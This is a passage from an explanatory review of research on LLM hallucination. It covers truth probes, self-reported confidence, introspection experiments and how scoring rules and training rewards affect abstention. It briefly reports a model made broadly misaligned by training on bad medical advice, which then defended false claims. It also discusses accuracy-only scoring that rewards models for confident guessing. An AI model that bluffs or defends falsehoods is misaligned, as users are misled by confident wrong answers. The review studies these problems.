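Most probes can perform well by separating A from D, where correctness and the model's judgement agree. They disagree in group B, which is correct but judged incorrect, and in group C, which is incorrect but judged correct. A probe that follows correctness should therefore score B higher than C, and one that follows the model's judgement should do the reverse.

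Lu's first direction was the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, which is a common way to build a truth probe. Lu took the hidden states from the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it. When Lu applied the maths direction to films, or the films direction to maths, C scored higher than B in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87.

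Lu then tried to separate the two influences. If each letter stands for the average hidden state in that group, then

judgement direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

On the other subject, the judgement direction ranked C above B, as it should, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction should have ranked B above C, but its AUROCs were only 0.17 to 0.44, so it tended to favour wrong answers that the model accepted. Lu found the same pattern when applying both directions to MMLU and TruthfulQA, and it remained in the maths and film tests after controlling for the length and probability of the answers.

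This test is difficult for any imperfect signal of truth. If a model judges its answers using the best evidence in its hidden states, groups B and C will consist of exactly the cases where that evidence was misleading, and a probe that reads the same evidence will make the same mistakes. Lu's results are therefore compatible with a signal that usually follows truth, but they suggest that such a probe will help little with errors the model itself fails to detect. More flexible probes might do better, since Lu tested only differences between averages.

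Training can also change the truth signal that a probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been made broadly misaligned by training on bad medical advice. On the probe's scale, false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible moved 0.28 of the way from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones. The facts had not changed, so this shift came from the change in the model. The model also stood by false claims 56% of the time when challenged.

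Role-play can also make probes fail, even though it barely shifted the scores of the historical errors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, particularly when they had to separate right from wrong answers given by the same character. Bürger, whose earlier work supported a universal truth direction, co-wrote the paper. The two studies' results may differ because Sturgeon's team placed ready-made statements in the user's turn, while von Klinski's team used the models' own responses.

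### A test that would separate truth from familiarity

Lu's approach of looking at conflicts also works for familiarity. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | People often say it | People rarely say it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Paris is in France | Scandium has the atomic number 21 |
| False | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | Alan Turing invented the power loom |

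A training set of simple facts and random errors mostly contrasts familiar truths (Paris) with unfamiliar falsehoods (the power loom), so truth and familiarity give the same ranking. Comparing an unfamiliar truth (scandium) with a familiar falsehood (the Great Wall) shows which one a probe follows. The probe should rank the scandium statement higher if it follows truth and lower if it follows familiarity. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth is not correlated with other properties, which here would mean training on both true and false statements, with familiar and unfamiliar examples of each.

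A test of whether the signal follows truth or familiarity must use wording that doesn't reveal which answers are right. The model must also have had a chance to learn the truth, because otherwise there may be nothing for a probe to detect. The answers should come from the model itself, since Lee and colleagues found that a signal in supplied answers may not carry over to answers the model generates.

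Cheang and colleagues compared errors about some people with correct answers about others. An even closer comparison would pair an associated error with a true statement about the same person and city, such as "Obama was born in Chicago" and "Obama taught in Chicago." The familiarity of either name cannot explain a difference in the internal signal between these sentences. Testing a probe on many such pairs would show whether it can detect that a model has applied a real association to the wrong question.

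Even this would not show whether the probe follows truth or expert opinion, since researchers label facts according to what experts believe. Researchers could separate the two by training a model only on text from before some date and testing a probe on claims that scientists later overturned. For the test to be fair, the evidence in those older texts would need to have already counted against the claims.

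## Can a model report its own uncertainty?

A chatbot's users can't probe its hidden states, but they can ask it how sure it is. Its answer is useful only if it reflects the information in those states, and it often leaves much of that information out.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared what models report about unsupported content with what can be detected from their hidden states. Four open models were each given a passage, a question and a response that another model had written using the passage. A linear probe on the reading model's hidden states detected whether the response contained anything the passage did not support, with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same model whether any part of the response was unsupported, and using the probability of "Yes" as the score, gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the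 probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses and the models had no such training. Still, the hidden states contained information about unsupported content, and the models' answers conveyed little of it.

The same gap appears with other questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites experiments in which probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the models' stated confidence was near chance.

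### Confidence in words and percentages

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence in its answer, for example "61%" (*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026). According to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the model's calibration held up moderately well on new kinds of question. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 and similar models to state their confidence. The models were poorly calibrated however the researchers asked.

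Results for recent models are mixed. In Kale's tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the confidence percentages the models gave ranged from no better than guessing to fairly informative.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models trivia questions. In a separate conversation, each model said yes or no when asked whether it knew the answer. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

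| | Correct answers | Says it knows, when right | Says it knows, when wrong | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

The last column is a measure of discrimination from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means "yes" is equally common for right and wrong answers. Under standard assumptions, a d′ of 0.95 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75.

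Gemini's self-reports matched its results on 91% of questions, the highest share of the three models. But all three would have done better by always saying they knew the answer, which would have raised Gemini's share to 93%. Claude was more cautious and said it didn't know the answer to 18% of the questions, but it got 82% of those right.

Most users never ask for a confidence rating, so the only sign of uncertainty they see is a hedge in the answer. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also stated rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These answers lacked necessary caveats, but we can't tell from that whether the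 models had any internal sign of doubt.

### Where a confidence rating comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when someone asks, or it might already have formed an estimate while answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating in words. The hidden state at each token depends only on the text up to that token, so the state at the line break can't reflect the request.

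Shifting the hidden state at the line break towards the pattern typical of high confidence raised the rating, and the opposite shift lowered it. These changes worked best in layers 21 to 25. Changes at the colon just before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35, and changes one token after the line break had no effect.

They also copied the line-break state from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two highly rated questions didn't have this effect. When they blocked attention between parts of the text, they found that information passed from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating.

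The rating therefore draws on an estimate that the model forms before anyone asks for a rating. This estimate also explained differences in the ratings that token probabilities did not, so it reflects more than how probable the words were. The ratings were still only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model may form the estimate by checking whether the answer fits the question, which it could do with anyone's answer.

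### Privileged access or a sense of difficulty?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. A model that outputs "I'm not sure" might likewise be detecting that its recall has failed, or it might have learned that questions of this kind are hard. Either could make its reports accurate, but only detecting the failure requires privileged access.

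A model can describe its own state accurately without introspecting. Comsa and Shanahan found in 2025 that, after writing a sentence, a model could correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But a model generally reports a low temperature when the prompt asks for a "factual" sentence, so it may be guessing from the prompt. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of a different model given the same prompt and sentence.

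In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models trained on the same behaviour, which Binder and colleagues attributed to the models' privileged access to themselves. Song and colleagues (2025) replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain.

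Lindsey takes the middle position that having the same learned concepts gives a model an advantage in predicting itself, but doesn't show that it examines its own processing. The advantage also often disappears outside simple tasks.

For hallucinations, the relevant test is whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model can predict them. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were 77.6% accurate, compared with 78.2% for Qwen2.5 72B's predictions about Llama. The similar scores are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they appear, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right and always predicting success would have done about as well.

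When the researchers also showed the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, including Llama's own. Qwen's greater knowledge of the material apparently mattered more than whether it had written the answer. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, on records of which questions eight different models had answered correctly. Its AUROC for predicting correctness on MMLU was 0.265 higher than that of Llama 3 70B's own confidence. Part of this advantage comes from the training, but the result shows that a model trained on a good record of past results can predict many of another model's errors without access to that model's internal states.

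Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a small exception. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets, the model's own states usually gave no clear advantage. But pairs of the three models they compared were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on one model could predict the other's results just by predicting whether the first would be right.

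The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on a model's own states now did about 5% better on factual questions, with an advantage in all nine comparisons, but no better in maths. This makes sense if models differ in which facts they have memorised but do badly on similar maths problems. The result also fits the small differences that Kadavath and colleagues found between two models with different pretraining data.

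The private signal is weak, though. All the probes did much worse on these questions than on the full sets. A signal that a probe can find also doesn't necessarily affect the model's statements about itself.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison partway through a model's response. A probe used the model's hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. It had an AUROC of 0.758, while a simple classifier given the same text scored 0.641. A fine-tuned language model predicted better from the text than the simple classifier did, and across questions the hidden states did not outperform every text-based method. The scores are uncertain because only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong.

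How much privileged access matters depends on the kind of hallucination. *Grounding Probes* used probes to detect statements that a supplied passage did not support. It applied them to the hidden states of models that hadn't written the responses, and one probe worked across responses from six models. An outside observer was at no disadvantage because the passage and the response contained all the necessary information. An invented birthday is different because the text doesn't show whether the model ever learned the real one.

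### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can also test a self-report by changing the internal state it is supposed to describe. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, did this with a method called concept injection:

1. Record a model's hidden state when the prompt asks about a word such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a direction that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its processing, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
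3. Add the direction to the model's hidden states in some trials and leave others unchanged.
4. Count a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, identifies the concept and reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept.

The order in step 4 matters because a model could otherwise see from its own output that it keeps writing about bread and infer that someone had injected the concept. Anyone else reading the output could make the same inference.

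Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so a positive report was informative. In one of the failures, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

To test whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. How often it reported an injected concept did depend on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

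*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how this works in Gemma 3 27B. Some features, which the paper calls gates, push the model towards answering "No" by default. An injected concept activates many other features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers set the gates back to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The circuit resembles the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppresses a default tendency to abstain.

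The ability came from post-training. The pretrained version of Gemma reported a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, training on example answers didn't fix this, but preference training cut false alarms to almost zero while preserving some real detections. Preference training seems to help with this task even though it appears to harm calibration. Post-training may also teach models to deny having internal states. Removing a direction linked to refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also gave false alarms in 7.3% of trials.

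Other researchers have questioned how introspective this is. Godet found that injections made a Mistral model more likely to answer yes even to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. A later test without yes-or-no answers still gave results above chance. Lederman and Mahowald suggested that the injection may make the model treat the prompt as improbable, and found that this could explain some but not all of the detections.

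Even if the reports are introspective, they concern an unusual state that a researcher created, and a model that makes up a birthday may not be in an unusual state. Lindsey also points out that a model can judge its own knowledge without introspection. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the circuit that recognises a familiar name appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. The model can therefore judge whether it knows a person without checking whether it can recall the fact in question. This apparently happened when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

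### Learning new facts without updating self-judgement

If a model's sense of what it knows is separate from the knowledge itself, training could change one without the other. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested this. They borrowed "feeling of knowing" from psychology, where it refers to a person's sense that they could answer a question. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly and calculated

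J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then trained seven models on answers to trivia questions and tested them on other trivia questions. In the last column, the models were also trained to judge whether they could answer.

| Model | Accuracy before and after learning answers | AUROC of J before | AUROC after learning answers | AUROC after judgement training too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
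| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the AUROC of their self-judgement fell in six. Most of the falls were small, and two of the models had already been close to guessing. The 7B model more often reported that it couldn't answer questions it would have got right, while the 14B and 32B models more often reported that they could answer questions they got wrong.

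Because these scores come from new questions, they don't measure how well the models judged the facts they had just learned. Another run with Qwen2.5 7B tested this by training on 5,000 questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but the AUROC of J fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy on new questions also fell, from 67.2% to 54.6%. Semantic entropy was little better than guessing after the training, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54.

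Using a more targeted method, Fu and colleagues edited 200 facts directly into a model's weights, which raised accuracy on those facts from 3.5% to 64.0%. The AUROC of J on them fell less, from 0.594 to 0.553.

To find where the judgement forms, the researchers garbled the subject of a question and restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. Restoring them about two-thirds of the way through the network best recovered the original yes-or-no judgement. In Qwen2.5 7B, the most effective layer was 20 or 21 of 28 across six versions of the prompt. Earlier research using the same technique had located recalled facts about one-third of the way through. The comparison is indirect because Fu and colleagues didn't repeat the measurement for recalled facts, and they caution that the location depends on the prompt and the method of intervention. But their training results fit the same pattern,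 since training on facts changed the early and middle layers most, while training on judgement mainly changed the late ones. This separation could explain why learning an answer doesn't automatically update the judgement.

Retraining can repair the judgement. Fu and colleagues developed a method that trains the judgement on several successive versions of the model as it learns new answers. After the update, the AUROC on new questions was 0.809, compared with 0.688 for the original model. An existing method reached 0.810 on a model that had not learned anything new, so the main benefit is keeping up with updates. Over three rounds of updates, the AUROC of a judgement trained only in the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while that of a judgement retrained each round stayed near 0.80.

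Retraining a model's self-judgement may not have to cover the new facts. Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained its self-judgement on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Because the events were fictional, the model could not have known them from pretraining, but it might still have recognised questions it had seen during the later training.

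The repaired judgement still relies on indirect cues. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people infer whether they know something from what comes to mind, rather than by inspecting their memories. Fu and colleagues found that the model whose judgement they had trained behaved similarly. On maths problems, the AUROC of J rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.91 with the model's full reasoning. That reasoning contained much of the evidence, which another model could also have read.

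The cues can also mislead the model. On 1,149 trivia questions that it had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts, J averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when they were nearly all the same. The model was most confident in the repeated errors, which semantic entropy also misses. In another test, the researchers put false but relevant sentences before the questions. J rose from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.7%.

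## Can training teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Fu and colleagues' training made models better at judging whether they could answer a question. But a model that judges well may still answer when it should abstain, because most tests and many training methods reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of getting a birthday right scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right, so the best policy under this scoring is never to abstain.

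Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade answers to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some factual errors and 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" could still score below a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also criticizes four older benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, for giving no credit for admitting uncertainty. On MMLU's four-option questions, even a random guess earns 0.25 points on average.

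Developers use such scores to choose between models. Kalai and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right when told never to abstain | 21.8% | 20.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its lead disappeared when both models had to guess, so o4-mini had scored higher only because it guessed more often.

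A penalty for errors changes the best policy. Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstaining earn 0 and a wrong answer lose L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability p of being right is above t = L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the threshold t is 75%. An answer that is 60% likely to be right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores +0.2 on average. Penalties of 1 and 9 give thresholds of 50% and 90%, and with no penalty the threshold is zero. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

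No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess when an error would do little harm and abstain when it would do serious harm. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before answering, instead applies a penalty of 4 without telling the products. This shows how cautious the products are by default, which matters because few users state such a rule.

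### Telling models the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) Each model answered the SimpleQA questions with no mention of scoring, and again with instructions equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. For a penalty of 3, the researchers told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and explained that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer.

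The researchers also tested a consistency check in which the model answers the question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
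| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Abstaining is pointless at a penalty of zero, so the improvement there came from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

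Without the check, the models did badly at the higher penalties. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reprints the scores for penalties of 3 and 9:

| Stated penalty | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

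All four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that always abstains would do. Stating the penalty did help. At a penalty of 9, GPT-5's answers to the questions without a stated penalty would have scored about −3.5, and Gemini's about −1.8. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

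### Following the threshold or the wording

More abstention doesn't necessarily mean a model is using the threshold. Moon gave the same kind of instructions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. In some runs, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Stated threshold | Without the added line | With the added line |
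| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

Adding one line of formatting greatly increased abstention. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have increased it, but instead reduced it very slightly. With the formatting line, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but this doesn't explain the results without the line.

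These models might ignore the threshold because they can't tell how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated a probability that it was correct (70%, for example), and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, a model following the rule would answer if the threshold was 50% and abstain if it was 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (the threshold makes no difference) to 1 (the model follows it exactly). Two larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

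The experiments by Wang's and Kumaran's teams left open the possibility that models can follow a stated threshold but don't work one out from a penalty. Moon's results count against this for small models, since the prompt stated the threshold. Larger models do respond to a stated threshold, but not precisely. Moon notes that in the experiments by Kumaran's team, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%.

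### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Training can also use accuracy-only scoring. Developers usually teach models to reason at length with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake.

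*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Some questions had no known answer, some left out necessary details, and others rested on a false premise. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, and it did harm even in maths and science, the subjects it focuses on. Using a larger model helped little.

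The accuracy-only reward is a plausible cause, though the comparison doesn't separate its effect from other effects of learning to reason at length. Reasoning models do seem able to recognise such questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that they represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

These models are more than a year old, and a question with no answer is different from one whose answer the model never learned. Moon ran a small, more recent comparison on ordinary factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, the standard version of OLMo 3 7B abstained on 69 of 100 questions and the reasoning version on 35. The 35 includes 17 replies in which the model ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, so it is an overestimate.

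### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that guessing with unjustified confidence costs something. The model reasons, gives an answer and states its confidence q as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging probability forecasts. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

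To see why honesty is the best policy here, suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average score is highest when q = p, which makes the last term zero. If its answer is 60% likely to be right, reporting 60% scores 0.36 on average and reporting 100% scores 0.20. With q = p, the average score is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

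Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model that gave answers with 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would average −0.24, but it could get a perfect score of zero by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about the calibration error reported for Humanity's Last Exam, which would be zero for a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence.

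The logarithmic score, another common way to score forecasts, doesn't work here. For a stated confidence q, it subtracts −ln q from the reward for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with an honest confidence of 60% then averages 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the absurd answer with 0% confidence again scores higher, at 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, the value of a right answer.

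Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. The last two columns show averages for six question sets the model hadn't trained on.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
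| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier reward barely reduced accuracy. The model trained only to answer correctly was never trained to state its confidence, so a fairer comparison is with the second model, which the researchers trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right. The two methods were close on HotpotQA. On other questions, the model trained with the Brier reward was clearly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But on maths problems in another experiment, the second model did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

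The Brier-trained model also wrote an analysis of its own doubts before stating its confidence. Without this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the accuracy-trained model for the same analysis only lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. But the Brier-trained model's average error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers on different attempts.

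This reward trains a model to state its confidence and leaves the decision to abstain to the user, so the same confidence score can serve one user who needs 50% certainty and another who needs 90%.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

The alternative is to train the model directly to decide when to abstain, with a reward for abstaining that lies between those for right and wrong answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this with filtering an unmodified model's answers. Their rewards followed the penalty rule on a different scale: at a threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and abstaining earned nothing.

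The researchers tested Qwen3 14B at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used. One filter rescaled P(True) to match the model's success rate on 500 trivia questions, and showed an answer only if the rescaled value was above the threshold. The other used a "selector", a copy of the model that they had trained on 8,000 answers to recognise correct ones. The table gives averages over both thresholds.

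| | Trivia questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Score, trivia | Score, NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | 28% | 22% | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Filter using P(True) | 20% | 23% | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Filter using the trained selector | 31% | 15% | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

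All three methods worked much better than telling the original model the threshold. The selector did best on trivia, where it answered more questions than the simpler filter and had a lower error rate. A partial check of the automatic grading found some right answers marked wrong, but correcting them barely changed the selector's advantage on trivia.

The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach abstention. The training runs used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, and results varied a lot between runs. In an earlier experiment with the same model, training with a reward that penalised errors produced a trivia score 0.17 higher than training with an accuracy-only reward.

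Terven and colleagues also identify an obstacle in their training method, which samples several replies to a question and compares each reply's reward with the average for the others. If every reply is an attempt to answer, each reward includes the same penalty t, which cancels out in the comparison. Training can then favour right answers over wrong ones, but it can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model already says it some of the time.

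Moon instead fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold, but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. In a follow-up with four training thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. Its caution was still fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%.

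A filter avoids this fragility because ordinary software applies the threshold. Across Moon's 12 small models, a filter based on P(True) answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the confidence scores have to be accurate for the questions being asked. When Moon rescaled them using trivia questions and applied them to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the filter answered too often at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than if it had always abstained. The filters in Terven and colleagues' study also scored below zero when they moved from trivia to NQ-Open.

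Training can sometimes do better than a filter. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) in which models each trained for a single error penalty outperformed a filter when penalties were high. A developer who knows in advance how heavily to penalize errors might therefore prefer training, but a general-purpose chatbot has to serve users whose tolerance for mistakes varies widely.

### How often current models guess

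In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and abstaining earns nothing, which makes the threshold 50%. Only three models scored above zero at launch. According to the accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, with 39% each, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, and Grok 4 to 64%. The benchmark calls this share the hallucination rate:

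hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, came out in October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67 out of 100. The gap between those two figures implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong, leaving about 9% that are partly right or declined. Of the 21% it didn't get fully right, then, about 57% (12 ÷ 21) were wrong answers, which is its hallucination rate.

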